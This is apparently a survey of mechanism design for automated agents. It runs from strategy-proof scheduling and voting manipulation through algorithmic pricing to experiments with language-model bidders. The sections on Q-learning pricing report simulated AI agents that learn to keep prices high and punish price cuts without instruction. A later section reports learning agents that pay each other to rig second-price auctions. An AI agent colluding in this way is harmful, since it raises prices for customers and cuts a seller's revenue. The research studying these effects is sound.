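Over two decades, researchers raised the proven minimum from 2 to 3 and then to about √n. Christodoulou, Koutsoupias and Kovács (2023) raised it to n in *A proof of the Nisan-Ronen conjecture*. They showed that every strategy-proof mechanism has a case in which one machine can do every task, each of the others can do a different one of them, and the mechanism gives them all to the first machine. The work then takes about n times as long as it would if the machines divided it. The result holds even with unlimited computing time, so the delay comes entirely from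 requiring the mechanism to be strategy-proof.

Randomised mechanisms reduce this factor by about half. Wang, Xu and Zhang (2026), in *Tight Analysis of Randomized Truthful Scheduling*, proved that if honesty only has to maximise each machine's expected payoff, no mechanism for n machines can guarantee a makespan below (n + 1)/2 times the ideal. An older mechanism guarantees (n + 5)/2 times the ideal. With 100 machines, the best possible guarantee therefore lies between 50.5 and 52.5 times the ideal makespan.

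Observing how long each task really took helps much more. Nisan and Ronen showed that a designer who has this information, and pays only after the work is done, can make honesty a dominant strategy and still get the shortest schedule. The payments compensate each machine for the time it used and add a bonus that shrinks as the makespan grows, so every owner wants the work finished quickly. An operator with reliable logs could use this scheme, but finding the shortest schedule can take impractically long. Using an approximate algorithm instead is risky, because an agent's payoff under VCG-style payments rises with the quality of the chosen outcome. If the algorithm misses the best outcome, an agent may gain by lying to steer it towards a better one.

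### False ballots that are hard to find

The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem guarantees that useful false ballots exist under every reasonable voting rule, but an agent still has to find one. Some computer scientists hoped that this would be too hard to compute, so agents would vote honestly. In 1989, John Bartholdi, Craig Tovey and Michael Trick showed that it is easy under many common rules, including the Borda count. The manipulator puts its favourite first and fills each later place with any option that can go there without beating the favourite. In the five-agent Borda example, an agent that supports A finds that B would win if placed second, so it puts C there instead.

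Bartholdi, Tovey and Trick also found a rule for which the search is *NP-hard*, meaning that no known method solves every case in a manageable time as the number of options grows. The rule scores options by their pairwise victories and breaks ties by the scores of the options they defeated. Two years later, Bartholdi and James Orlin proved the same for instant-runoff voting. Both rules are easy to apply, but manipulating them is hard even for an agent that knows every other ballot.

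NP-hardness gives only limited protection against manipulation. Three options have only six possible rankings without ties, and ten have about 3.6 million, so a computer can try them all. NP-hardness also concerns only the most difficult cases, and manipulation may be easy in others. In 2008, Ehud Friedgut, Gil Kalai and Noam Nisan studied elections with three options and random preferences. They proved that if a voting rule treats the options alike and isn't close to dictatorial, some voter's chance of gaining from a random false ballot falls no faster than in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of voters. Later work found similar results for more options.

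A large electorate can also protect a vote from manipulation by small coalitions. Ariel Procaccia and Rosenschein showed in 2007 that, for a broad class of point-based rules and random votes, a coalition much smaller than the square root of the number of voters can almost never change the result, while one much larger than that almost always can. The threshold is around 100 for 10,000 voters, but the result offers no such protection to a committee of five agents.

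### Several names for one agent

Online, an agent may also be able to vote or bid more than once. In the VCG example with two time slots, agent 1 values the pair at 10, and two rivals win both slots for nothing by each bidding 11 for a different slot. One agent can do the same alone by registering under two names. Suppose agent 2 values the pair at 8 and either slot alone at 0. If agent 2 bids honestly, agent 1 wins and pays 8. If agent 2 instead bids 11 for slot A under one name and 11 for slot B under another, both names win and neither pays anything. Agent 2 gains 8, and welfare and revenue fall exactly as they did when two rivals colluded.

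Makoto Yokoo, Yuko Sakurai and Shigeo Matsubara analysed such *false-name bidding* in papers from around 2000. They proved that no auction for packages of items can be immune to it while being both always efficient and individually rational. VCG is safe from it when the bidders regard the items as substitutes, and the same condition also protects VCG against the collusion in the original example.

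An operator can prevent the fraud by selling both slots only as a pair in a second-price auction, which makes a second name useless. But if agents 2 and 3 each want one slot and value it at 8, the pair goes to agent 1 for a welfare of 10, when separate sales could have produced 16. In 2010, Atsushi Iwasaki, Yokoo and colleagues showed that some loss of this kind is unavoidable. Under mild assumptions, an auction of m items that is immune to false names can't guarantee more than a fraction 2/(m + 1) of the possible welfare, which is two thirds for two items and one fifth for nine.

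Voting is even more vulnerable to false identities, because a ballot costs nothing. Even majority voting between two options stops being strategy-proof when an agent can create extra voters. Vincent Conitzer showed in 2008 that the most responsive rule that resists this manipulation follows the voters if they are unanimous and otherwise tosses a coin. Verifying identities is therefore usually better than adopting a rule that works without verification.

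### Programs that read one another

A program can also show another party exactly how it will decide, which people can't easily do. Suppose two agents share a network link, and each can send data at moderate or full speed. If both choose moderate speed, each gets a payoff of 3. If only one chooses full speed, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. If both choose full speed, each gets 1. Full speed is the dominant strategy, so both agents choose it and get 1.

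In *Program Equilibrium* (2004), Moshe Tennenholtz let each player submit a program that can read the other player's program before it acts. Suppose both players submit the program "if the other program's text is identical to mine, choose moderate speed; otherwise choose full speed". Each then gets 3. A player that submits anything else faces full speed and gets at most 1, so neither has a reason to change. Tennenholtz proved that programs can sustain a wide range of outcomes in a single encounter, provided each player gets at least as much as it could guarantee itself. J. V. Howard had described a similar program in 1988.

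The players need to know that the program they read is the one that will run. Comparing texts is also fragile, since an extra space is enough to keep two cooperative programs from cooperating. In 2014, Mihály Bárász and colleagues described programs that cooperate if they can prove that the other program will cooperate, which works even when the programs are written differently. Bidders that can read each other's code could equally use it to commit to low bids, so none of this favours an auction's designer in particular.

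### Mechanisms found by computer

Economists usually look for one mechanism that works in a class of situations. In 2002, Conitzer and Tuomas Sandholm proposed *automated mechanism design*, in which a computer searches for the best mechanism for one situation. The designer specifies the goal, the possible outcomes, and each agent's possible types and their probabilities. The computer then calculates the probability of each outcome for each combination of reports, together with any payments. The requirements of honesty and individual rationality can be written as linear inequalities, so if the mechanism may choose outcomes by lottery, standard linear programming software can find the optimum.

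Such a search can produce rules that a person might not think of. Suppose an operator has a fast machine and a slow one, and payments are impossible. An agent with an urgent job values the fast machine at 10 and the slow one at 2, while an agent with a routine job values them at 5 and 4. Both kinds of job are equally likely, and the operator has other work, worth 3, for the fast machine whenever the agent doesn't use it. Giving the fast machine only to urgent jobs would be best, but an agent with a routine job would then claim that its job was urgent. Always giving the agent the fast machine gives an average total value of 7.5.

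The best mechanism assigns routine jobs to the slow machine. An agent that reports an urgent job gets the fast machine with probability 0.8 and otherwise gets nothing. An agent with a routine job has an expected payoff of 4 whether it lies or not, so honesty is an equilibrium, and the average total rises to 7.8. The mechanism sometimes turns away an urgent job while the slow machine is idle because, if the agent got the slow machine instead, agents with routine jobs would gain by lying.

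The approach has computational limits. With three agents, four types each and five outcomes, the program has to choose 320 probabilities, and with ten agents it has to choose more than five million. Conitzer and Sandholm also showed that if the designer rules out lotteries, finding the best mechanism is in general NP-hard, even for a single agent.

### Search advertising

The first large-scale auctions with software bidders drew little on this research. In 1997, the search company GoTo, later renamed Overture, began selling places next to its search results. Advertisers named a price per click, the highest bidder got the top place, and everyone paid their own bid.

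Suppose there are two places, which bring 100 and 80 clicks, and three advertisers that value a click at 10, 8 and 2. The third will bid no more than 2, so the other two start just above 2 and outbid each other for the top place by a cent at a time. Once the top place costs more than about 3.20 a click, the advertiser with value 8 would rather have the second place for just over 2, since (8 − 3.20) × 100 and (8 − 2) × 80 both equal 480. It drops its bid, the leader cuts its own bid to just above that, and the bids start rising again. Advertisers used programs to revise their bids, and Benjamin Edelman and Michael Ostrovsky later found this saw-tooth pattern in Overture's records.

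In 2002, Google adopted a different rule, which economists call the *generalised second-price auction*. Each advertiser pays the next-highest bid for every click. Google also adjusted bids for how likely users were to click on each advertisement. By 2005, these auctions brought in nearly all of its revenue of about $6 billion.

The rule looks like Vickrey's but isn't strategy-proof. If all three advertisers bid honestly, the first pays 8 per click and gains (10 − 8) × 100 = 200. By bidding 7, it would take second place at a price of 2 and gain (10 − 2) × 80 = 640. Under VCG, it would pay 320 for the loss it causes the others, which is 20 clicks worth 8 each to the second advertiser and 80 clicks worth 2 each to the third. Its gain would then be 680, so it would have no reason to move down.

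Edelman, Ostrovsky and Michael Schwarz showed in 2007 that the generalised second-price auction nevertheless has an equilibrium that gives advertisers the same places and payments as VCG. In the example, the second advertiser bids 3.20 instead of 8, and the other two bid their values. But some other equilibria put the wrong advertiser on top. If the first advertiser bids 3 and the others bid their values, the second gets the top place, and no advertiser can gain by changing its bid alone. Welfare is then 1,600 instead of 1,640.

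Edelman and colleagues suggested that search companies kept the rule partly because VCG is hard to explain and switching to it could be expensive. If a company switched overnight while advertisers were bidding 10, 3.20 and 2, the first advertiser would pay 224 for its clicks instead of 320, and the company's revenue would fall from 480 to 384. The loss would last until the second advertiser learned that it could safely bid 8 under VCG.

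## Learning agents and learned mechanisms, 2019 to 2023

In the early search auctions, advertisers' programs kept revising their bids in response to one another. An agent that learns by trial and error goes further by recording what its actions earn and repeating the ones that did well. The other agents are learning at the same time, so the payoff of an action can change while the agent is still estimating it. The designer therefore has to predict where learning will lead, which may be an unintended equilibrium or no equilibrium.

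### Pricing by trial and error

In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) let learning agents set the prices of two simulated firms with similar products. Each unit cost 1 to make. Firms competing for one period would each charge about 1.47, and firms maximising their joint profit would each charge about 1.92.

The agents used *Q-learning*, which keeps a table of estimates of how much each action is worth in each situation. Here an action was one of 15 prices, and a situation was the pair of prices from the previous period, so each table had 225 × 15 = 3,375 entries. After every period, the agent updated one entry:

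new estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × (profit + δ × best estimate in the next situation).

The learning rate α controls how fast new experience replaces old, and δ is the discount factor, here 0.95. The agents began by choosing prices at random and gradually shifted to the price with the highest estimated value. They could not communicate, and nobody instructed them to keep prices high.

Once their behaviour had settled, the agents earned between 70% and 90% of the extra profit that perfect collusion would have brought, depending on how they learned and explored. In the setting that Calvano and colleagues studied most closely, the agents earned 85% of this extra profit, so each firm earned about 44% more than under competition. The 85% share fell to 64% with three firms and 56% with four.

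High prices alone don't prove collusion, because the agents might have failed to discover that a lower price would be more profitable. Calvano and colleagues therefore waited until learning had ended, then forced one agent to cut its price for one period. If both had been charging 1.78, the other agent responded with about 1.54, and the two then gradually returned to their old prices, usually within five to seven periods. In more than 95% of cases, this response made the cut unprofitable. The extra profit also shrank when the agents had no memory or cared little about the future, as expected if the threat of punishment sustains the high prices.

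### Strategy or poor exploration

Critics doubt that the threat of punishment explains the prices. In *Artificial Collusion*, den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel (2022) showed that non-collusive strategies can produce the same price pattern after a forced price cut. They also found that a simple alternative pricing rule outperforms Q-learning, so a firm would have little reason to keep using Q-learning. The 2026 version of the paper adds that the simulated firms adopt the same algorithm at the same moment with the same settings, and argues that real competitors would probably need an explicit agreement to do that.

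*Less than meets the eye* (Lambin, 2024) offers another explanation for the high prices. The agents first estimate what each price earns while their rivals are also choosing at random, so the estimates can be far from what the prices earn later. If all agents stop exploring together, the errors persist and no agent discovers that undercutting would be profitable. Lambin reports high prices in the same market even when the agents have no memory and therefore cannot punish rivals.

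Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (*Algorithmic collusion*, 2023) accept that some high prices are spurious but attribute them to a particular way of exploring. They simulated two firms selling identical products, with a cost of 1 per unit and buyers willing to pay up to 2. Agents without memory that explored at random learned to charge about 1.07, the lowest available price above cost. Other agents started with unrealistically high estimates of what every price would earn. These agents lower their estimate for each price they try, then move to whichever price still looks best. They can settle on a high price without learning that a lower one would earn more.

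The difference between the two markets may explain part of this disagreement. A firm that undercuts its rival wins every customer when products are identical, but only some customers when products differ, as in Lambin's simulations. A learning agent can therefore detect the benefit of undercutting more easily when products are identical.

The distinction between strategy and accident is also less sharp than the dispute suggests. According to *Algorithmic and Human Collusion* (2025), the most successful Q-learning agents in a simplified market follow a rule called *win-stay, lose-shift*, which means they repeat an action that did well and change one that did badly. Suppose both agents charge a high price and one cuts its price. The cut pays off, so that agent keeps its low price, while the other does badly and switches to a low price too. Both now earn little, so both return to the high price.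 The second agent's switch punishes the cut, although neither agent has to anticipate anything.

Another objection is that the agents learn too slowly. With typical settings, the agents of 2020 needed about 850,000 periods to settle, or 97 years at one price per hour. Frick (2026), in *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing*, cut this to about 50,000 periods, or six years, with newer algorithms that also use each result to learn about nearby prices. In 36% of the simulations, the agents learned punishments that made a one-period price cut unprofitable. Frick also cites a 2023 study of German petrol stations, which found that margins rose by almost a third when nearby competitors adopted pricing algorithms. That study could not show why margins rose, so it doesn't resolve the dispute.

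Customers pay the same high price whether it results from agents' imperfect exploration or their fear of retaliation, but the remedy depends on the cause. Abada and Lambin (2020) attribute similar results among simulated battery operators to imperfect exploration, and suggest that a regulator could intervene while the agents are still learning. That would be less useful against agents that have good reason to fear retaliation. In *Institutional AI*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) found that enforced rules cut severe collusion among language-model agents from 50% of runs to 5.6%.

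### Regret

Results like these depend on the details of one algorithm. Theorists can make broader predictions by assuming only that agents end up with little *regret*. An agent's regret is the difference between what it earned and what it would have earned by always taking the single best action, if the others had acted as they did. Write aₜ for the agent's action in round t, oₜ for the others' actions, and u for its payoff. After T rounds,

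R(T) = maxₐ Σₜ u(a, oₜ) − Σₜ u(aₜ, oₜ).

Suppose an agent values an item at 10 and bids 4 in two auctions in which the winner pays its bid. Its rival bids 3 and then 5, so the agent wins once and earns 6. The best fixed whole-number bid, 6, would have earned 4 + 4 = 8, so the agent's regret is 2. An agent is *no-regret* if its average regret over T rounds, R(T)/T, falls to zero as T grows. Many standard learning algorithms have this property, and bids in large advertising auctions are broadly consistent with it.

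When all agents have no regret, their joint behaviour approaches a *coarse correlated equilibrium*, a pattern of play in which no agent would gain by committing in advance to one fixed action. An example from *Auctions between Regret-Minimizing Agents* (Kolumbus and Nisan, 2021) shows how weak this requirement is. Two agents each value an item at 1, and the winner pays its bid. Their bids always match, at 0, 0.46, 0.64 or 0.73 with equal frequency, and a coin toss decides who wins. Each agent earns 0.271 on average. A fixed bid just above 0.46 would win half the time and earn just under 0.27, and no other fixed bid does better. Neither agent has regret, yet the seller receives only 0.46 on average for an item that competition should sell for almost 1.

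### Misreporting to one's own agent

Advertisers often report their value for a click to a program, which then bids for them in a long series of auctions. Kolumbus and Nisan asked whether a principal, such as an advertiser, should report its true value to an agent that learns how to bid. Their main example is the *multiplicative weights* algorithm, which gives a weight to every bid up to the reported value. After each auction, it raises the weights of bids that would have earned more, then picks its next bid with probability proportional to the weights.

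In a second-price auction, honest bidding is a dominant strategy, but these agents don't fully learn it. Suppose agent 1's principal reports a value of 1 and agent 2's reports 0.5. Agent 1 soon learns to bid above 0.5 every time. Agent 2's bids then all lose and earn nothing, so it gets no further evidence that bidding 0.5 is better than bidding 0.1, and it keeps spreading its bids between 0 and 0.5. As a result, agent 1 pays about 0.27 on average, when it would have paid 0.5 if both agents had bid honestly.

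This gives principals a reason to lie. If agent 1's principal values the item at 0.4 and says so, its agent almost always loses. By reporting 1 instead, the principal wins every auction after the first few, pays about 0.27 and gains about 0.13 each time. A still higher report lowers the price further, because agent 1 shuts agent 2 out even sooner and agent 2 learns less about which bids are good.

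The result is the opposite in a first-price auction. Agent 1 pays what it bids, so it has a reason to lower its bids. Whenever it bids below 0.5, agent 2 can win at a profit and learns to bid close to 0.5. In simulations, agent 1 ends up winning with bids just above 0.5. The principals therefore face what amounts to a second-price auction, in which the winner pays roughly the value the loser reported, and they do best by reporting their true values. Kolumbus and Nisan proved this for a large class of algorithms that rarely choose actions with poor past results, provided the agents' behaviour settles into a stable pattern.

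In some auctions, principals can gain by misreporting their values even under the first-price rule. Kolumbus and Nisan simulated the sale of two advertising places of different quality, with each winner paying its own bid. One principal gained by exaggerating its value as much as possible, and the other by understating its value somewhat. Together they captured 89% of the total value and left 11% to the auctioneer, compared with 31% when both were honest.

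Their companion paper, *How and Why to Manipulate Your Own Agent* (2021), finds similar incentives in other simple games. A designer who wants to keep a strategy-proof rule therefore has to check both how principals will instruct their agents and how the agents will play. Changing the learning process may also help, since earlier work showed that agents in a second-price auction learn to bid honestly if they all first bid at random for long enough.

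### Steering learners with payments

A designer can also pay agents while they learn. In *Steering No-Regret Learners to a Desired Equilibrium*, Zhang, Farina and colleagues (2026) study a designer who observes a repeated game and may add payments but not impose fines. They assume only that the agents have no regret once their payoffs include these payments.

Suppose two agents each choose between an old and a new message format. The old format always earns an agent 0.5. The new one earns each agent 1 if both use it, but an agent that uses it alone gets nothing. If both start with the old format, neither gains by switching alone. The designer can promise 1 plus a small bonus to any agent that uses the new format while the other doesn't, and only the bonus if both use it. The new format then earns an agent more than 1 whatever the other does, so both learn to use it. Once they do, the designer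 pays each agent only the bonus.

A larger bonus makes learning more reliable but costs more in every round. Zhang and colleagues balance the two by choosing a smaller bonus for a longer game. If regret over T rounds grows in proportion to √T, the average payment per round and the frequency of unwanted outcomes both shrink in proportion to T^(−1/4), so halving them takes 16 times as many rounds. With two agents, payoffs between 0 and 1, and regret of at most √T on Zhang and colleagues' scale, the average payment to each agent over 100 million rounds is guaranteed to be at most 0.057.

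The total payment must still grow without limit. An agent can pass up any fixed sum and still have an average regret per round that approaches zero, so with a fixed budget, agents might ignore the payments until the money runs out and carry on as before.

Steering costs more when each round consists of several moves and the designer sees only the moves the agents actually make. Rewarding a move that also occurs in the desired equilibrium would mean paying forever. The designer can instead reward agents for sticking to the plan after another agent departs from it, but such situations may be so rare that only a very large reward would matter. Zhang and colleagues proved that no fixed limit on the payment per round is enough for all games of this kind. Steering works if the limit can rise with the length of the game, but halving the average payment takes 256 times as many rounds.

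Some equilibria require agents to randomise, and payments alone can't always lead agents to them. When they can't, the designer also needs to privately recommend an action to each agent in every round. The designer can do the randomising itself and reward agents for following the recommendations. This lets it steer agents to any equilibrium in which following the recommendations is each agent's best response. If it can observe the agents' full strategies, it can also search for the best such equilibrium while steering.

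All these methods require the designer to know the agents' payoffs, which mechanism design usually treats as private. In 2025, Brian Hu Zhang, Tao Lin, Yiling Chen and Tuomas Sandholm showed that a designer can learn the payoffs of no-regret agents by varying the payments and watching how they respond, and can then steer the agents.

### Auctions designed by neural networks

Learning can also produce the rules. The linear programs of automated mechanism design become too large to solve when bidders have values for many items. In *Optimal Auctions through Deep Learning* (2019), Paul Dütting, Zhe Feng and colleagues replaced them with neural networks, which are functions with many adjustable numbers. One network converts bids into each bidder's chance of getting each item, and a second converts the bids into payments. No payment exceeds the bidder's reported value for what it gets, so an honest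 bidder can't lose by taking part.

Training uses random samples of bidders' values. For each sample, the program searches for the false report that would benefit each bidder most. It then adjusts the networks to raise revenue and reduce the gains from lying. Dütting and colleagues also use the term "regret", but for the gain from a false report in a single auction.

They tested the method on problems with known solutions. In one, a seller has two items and faces one buyer, whose value for each is spread evenly between 0 and 1. The best rule charges about 0.67 for one item and 0.86 for both, and earns 0.549 on average. The trained networks earned 0.554. This exceeded the optimum only because their auction was not quite strategy-proof, though the average gain from lying was below 0.001. The best auction for three bidders and ten items is unknown. In that setting, the networks earned 5.54,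 about 4% more than selling each item in its own optimal auction.

Keeping the average gain from lying small is weak protection against software bidders, which can search for profitable lies as thoroughly as the designer did. In 2024, Tonghan Wang, Yanchen Jiang and David Parkes fixed this weakness with a method called GemNet. It gives each bidder a menu of items and prices that depends only on the other bids, then picks the best option for that bidder according to its own bid, so the bidder cannot gain by lying. After training, GemNet adjusts the prices so that bidders never choose the same item.

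### Taxes and redistribution

In *The AI Economist* (2020), Stephan Zheng, Alexander Trott and colleagues trained a program to set taxes in a simulated economy. Four agents with different skills gathered wood and stone, traded them, and built houses for income. At the start of each tax year, the program chose a rate for each of seven income brackets, and every agent received an equal share of the revenue. The program was trained to maximise the product of total output and a measure of equality. It learned at the same time as the agents, so every change in taxes altered what the agents were learning. Zheng and colleagues therefore had to phase the taxes in gradually to keep training stable.

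The learned taxes scored 16% higher on this measure than the best alternative, a prominent formula by the economist Emmanuel Saez. Compared with no taxes at all, equality rose by 47% and output fell by 11%. The agents also learned to avoid tax by alternating between high and low incomes. In a simpler version of the game with human players, a learned schedule only matched the Saez formula on the combined measure. In 2022, Jiachen Yang and colleagues found better taxes for the simulated economy with a program that accounts for how its taxes change what the agents learn.

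Zheng and colleagues chose the balance between output and equality themselves, but Raphael Koster, Jan Balaguer and colleagues (2022), in *Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI*, let people vote on it. Four players received unequal numbers of coins and decided how many to put into a common fund, which grew by 60% before a rule divided it among them. If the rule divides the fund equally, players get back only 0.4 coins for each coin they contribute, so each does best by contributing nothing. If it divides the fund in proportion to contributions, everyone gains by contributing, but inequality remains. For example, if one player starts with 10 coins, the others start with 2 each, and all of them contribute everything, the rich player ends up with 16 coins and the others with 3.2 each.

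Koster and colleagues recorded people playing under various payout rules, trained simulated players to contribute and vote like them, and then trained a program to find a rule that would win the simulated votes. This rule rewarded players mainly for the share of their own coins that they contributed, and gave very little to those who contributed less than about half. New groups of people tried the learned rule alongside equal division, proportional division and a third standard rule, and the majority preferred the learned rule each time.

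A rule that wins votes may still treat a minority badly, and in this game three of the four players usually start poor. In 2025, Koster and colleagues reported a similar experiment on sharing a resource that can run out. The learned rule sustained the resource better than standard rules, and a simplified version that people could understand was even more popular.

### Contracts between learning agents

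Agents can also change their own incentives if they can make binding agreements. Without a contract, the two agents that share a network link both choose full speed and earn 1 each, although each would earn 3 if both chose moderate speed. Suppose they sign a contract that requires an agent using full speed to pay the other 3. If only one agent uses full speed, it keeps 2 of its 5, less than the 3 it would earn at moderate speed. If both use full speed, the payments cancel and each earns 1, but either could earn 3 by switching alone to moderate speed. Moderate speed is therefore the dominant strategy under the contract, and each agent earns 3 instead of 1 by signing.

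Phillip Christoffersen, Andreas Haupt and Dylan Hadfield-Menell (2023) generalised this idea in *Get It in Writing*. One agent proposes a contract, which takes effect only if all the others accept. They proved that if the agents can observe everything relevant and the range of possible contracts is wide enough, every equilibrium without empty threats maximises the agents' total payoff. Learning agents also found such outcomes in simulations of traffic, pollution and a shared resource.

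The theorem doesn't guarantee a fair division. In the example, the proposer could demand a further payment of 2 for moderate speed, leaving itself with 5 and the other agent with 1. The other agent would then get no more than it would without a contract. Agents can also have trouble learning which contracts are worth signing. A 2024 extension of the work introduced a training method for this problem and showed that a wider range of contracts still raises welfare when agents can't observe everything.

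Agreements that benefit the agents can hurt a designer who isn't a party to them. *Games with Payments between Learning Agents* (2024) shows that principals in a second-price auction have a reason to let their learning agents pay one another. If agent 1 values the item at 1 and agent 2 values it at 0.5, agent 1 can pay agent 2 a little for each bid of zero. Agent 2 earns more than it would by losing without a payment, agent 1 gets the item for almost nothing, and the auctioneer's revenue can fall to zero.

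## Language-model agents in auctions and matching markets since 2023

Learning agents find out what a rule rewards by trying it thousands of times. A language-model agent can read the rules but has to act on them straight away, perhaps in the only auction it will ever enter. It needs no practice if it understands that honesty is a dominant strategy. People often don't understand this, and in experiments with second-price auctions they tend to bid more than the item is worth to them. Economists have therefore looked for rules whose best strategy is easier to recognise.

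### Obvious strategy-proofness

In 2017, the economist Shengwu Li proposed a stricter standard called *obvious strategy-proofness*. It requires that, at the first point where the honest strategy and any other strategy would have an agent act differently, the worst outcome the agent could get by staying honest is at least as good as the best outcome it could get by deviating.

A clock auction, in which the price rises as bidding goes on, meets this standard. Suppose agent A values an hour of computing time at 10 and the price has reached 6. If A leaves now, it gets nothing, which is also the worst that can happen if it plans to stay until the price reaches 10. Once the price is 10, A can gain nothing by staying and might take a loss. A can work this out without thinking about the other bidders.

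A sealed second-price auction doesn't meet the standard. If A bids its true value of 10, it might lose and get 0. If it bids 9, it might face rivals that bid nothing and gain 10. The worst honest outcome is therefore worse than the best dishonest one. Bidding 10 against those same rivals would also gain 10, but A can only see that honesty is safe by comparing the two bids separately for each possible set of rival bids.

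### Sealed bids and clocks

Zhu, Shah and Parkes (2026), in *Engineering Simplicity*, tested whether the difference matters to language models. Three copies of a model bid for an item, each with a private value drawn at random from 0 to 49 dollars. In one version, they submitted sealed bids under the second-price rule. In the other, the price rose by 50 cents at a time, and each bidder said whether it would stay or leave. The experimenters chose four models from 2024 and early 2025 because these still made enough mistakes to study. The models also ranked four schools under deferred acceptance, where students do best to rank honestly. The ranking error is the share of school pairs that a model put in the wrong order.

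| Model | Mean bid error, sealed | Mean bid error, clock | Ranking error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | −0.5 | −0.1 | 5.8% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | −1.6 | −1.2 | 7.6% |
| GPT-4o | −3.3 | −0.5 | 1.0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | −5.3 | −0.3 | 2.6% |

All four models bid too low on average, unlike people. The most common plan they wrote before bidding was to bid just below the item's value to keep a profit margin, which may explain the low bids. This plan makes sense when the winner pays its own bid, but GPT-4o seems to have followed it under every payment rule. Its bids averaged 82% of its value when the winner paid the highest bid and 88% when the winner paid the second-highest or third-highest bid, even though an agent can gain by bidding above its value under a third-price rule.

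The clock removed most of the error for GPT-4o and Gemma, and much less of it for Gemini, even though the bidders did not learn when their rivals left. It also makes the auction longer, since a bidder that stays until 30 dollars answers about 60 questions instead of one.

Li's property may not explain all of this, because the clock also replaces the choice of a number with a yes-or-no question and keeps the current price in view. Zhu and colleagues cite an experiment with human bidders in which seeing the clock and learning who had left both improved bidding, while bidding step by step brought no significant further improvement.

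The matching version of the test is less informative. Deferred acceptance has an obviously strategy-proof form only for some patterns of school priorities, so Zhu and colleagues used one of those. In their procedure, a student with top priority at some school says whether it is their favourite among those left. If the student says yes, the match is final immediately. Claude answered or chose wrongly in 16 of 194 decisions, Gemma in 3 of 210, and the other two models made no errors. An error rate per decision can't be compared with a share of misordered pairs, so it is unclear from these results whether the sequential form helped.

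### What a sentence of explanation does

Designers who can't change a procedure can still describe it differently. Zhu and colleagues still had models rank all the schools, but told them that rejections "only redirect, never eliminate" and that the ranking affects only the order in which schools consider them. The average ranking error fell from 4.2% to 0.2%. In the sealed auction, they told bidders that a bid determines whether they win but not what they pay. The average absolute difference between bid and value fell from $3.20 to $1.95. Explaining what happens after a win and after a loss reduced it to $1.29. The auction results are tentative because the researchers tried twenty such texts, and neither improvement quite reaches the usual standard of statistical significance after correcting for that number.

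Several prompts that sound like good advice made play worse:

- Asking bidders what they expected the others to do raised the average distance from 3.16 to 3.93 dollars. In the school task, asking what others expected *them* to do raised the ranking error to 9.1%.
- Asking students to think one rejection ahead raised the ranking error to 7.8%, and to 12.7% for Gemma.
- Telling the models to be risk-averse raised the average distance to 4.71 dollars and the ranking error to about 19%.

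A risk-averse agent has no reason to misreport under a strategy-proof rule. But a principal might well tell an agent to "be careful with my money", and that instruction can cancel the benefit of a well-written description.

The models' stated reasons were a poor guide to their behaviour. Bids improved after the helpful sentence about bids was added to the prompt, but none of the 600 plans written after it repeated its point. A different prompt asked bidders to consider the worst case. The share of plans that did so rose from 2% to 43%, but the bids did not detectably improve. An operator that judged its market by the agents' explanations would therefore have preferred the wrong prompt.

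### A stronger model misreads the rule

In an appendix, Zhu and colleagues report results from running the sealed auction with GPT-5, GPT-5 mini, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Bids differed from values by an average of 3 cents. Many of these models' plans contained a correct argument that bidding truthfully is a dominant strategy, so the clock and the explanations could improve almost nothing.

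One rewording still caused large errors. It said that the highest bid by any other player would set the bidder's "price to win", and that a bidder who exceeded this price would win and pay it. This accurately describes a second-price auction, and the experimenters adapted it from research on helping people recognise that honest bidding is the best strategy. Claude Sonnet 5 had bid its exact value under the usual wording, but with the rewording its bids were 8.7 dollars away from its value on average. It often mistook the auction for one in which winners pay their own bids, and correctly calculated the equilibrium bid for that auction, which is two thirds of the bidder's value when there are three bidders. A third of the average value of 24.50 dollars is about 8.20, so this mistake is large enough to explain most of the error. Gemini 2.5 Flash also got worse, but the two GPT-5 models didn't.

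Sonnet 5 reasoned well but about the wrong game. This differs from the failures of older models such as GPT-4o, which followed a rough habit and was usually off by a few dollars. Better reasoning doesn't help much with Sonnet 5's error, but testing the auction description on each model beforehand would. Such testing is harder in an open marketplace, where the operator may not know which models participants use.

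### Central matching against free negotiation

Language-model agents could also find matches by talking to each other instead of using a mechanism. *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* compares the two approaches in markets with five applicants and five places, using GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. All participants knew each other's preferences, which makes profitable lies easiest to find. The experimenters presented the same problem as a job market, as school admissions and as nursery allocation, with five sets of preferences, and ran each combination 100 times.

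In the negotiations, agents exchanged messages for up to 30 rounds and could make and accept formal applications. When conversation partners were chosen at random, no combination produced stable matchings more than 60% of the time. Deferred acceptance produced them at least 86% of the time in every combination. Negotiation did better when applicants chose whom to approach. Its rate of stable matchings was still below 70% in most combinations, but it reached 99% or 100% in three, so negotiation can work when the preferences suit it.

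The gap was larger for Pareto efficiency among the applicants. Letting applicants choose in a random order produced a Pareto-efficient outcome at least 99% of the time, while negotiation between random pairs did so at most 46% of the time.

Applicants were mostly as truthful as theory predicts. Under the random order, 99% to 100% of them submitted their true rankings. In two of the markets, where people had faced the same preferences and instructions, 95% of the models' rankings under deferred acceptance were truthful, compared with about 55% of people's.

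The same comparison covered a variant called *efficiency-adjusted deferred acceptance*. It finds applicants who displace someone at a school and later lose the place themselves, cancels those applications, and runs the procedure again. Applicants end up better off, but some can gain by lying. People were nevertheless more honest under the variant than under ordinary deferred acceptance, with an honesty rate of about 70%. The models were less honest under the variant, as the theory predicts, but their rate of 87% was still higher than people's, which the experimenters had not expected.

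### The Boston mechanism

Honesty dropped most sharply under the *Boston mechanism*, which Boston's public schools used. Applicants rank the schools, and in the first round each school considers those who ranked it first. Unlike in deferred acceptance, each acceptance is final, so a place filled in the first round is not available to a better candidate who applies in the second.

Suppose agents 1 and 2 both rank the machines X, Y, Z, and agent 3 ranks them Y, X, Z. Each machine can take one agent. X's owner prefers agent 1 to the others, and Y's owner prefers agent 2. If all three agents report their true rankings, X takes agent 1 and Y takes agent 3 in the first round. Agent 2 then applies to Y, which is full, and ends up with Z. If agent 2 ranks Y first instead, it gets Y. Under deferred acceptance, agent 2 would get Y by reporting its true ranking, because Y's owner would drop agent 3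 when agent 2 applied.

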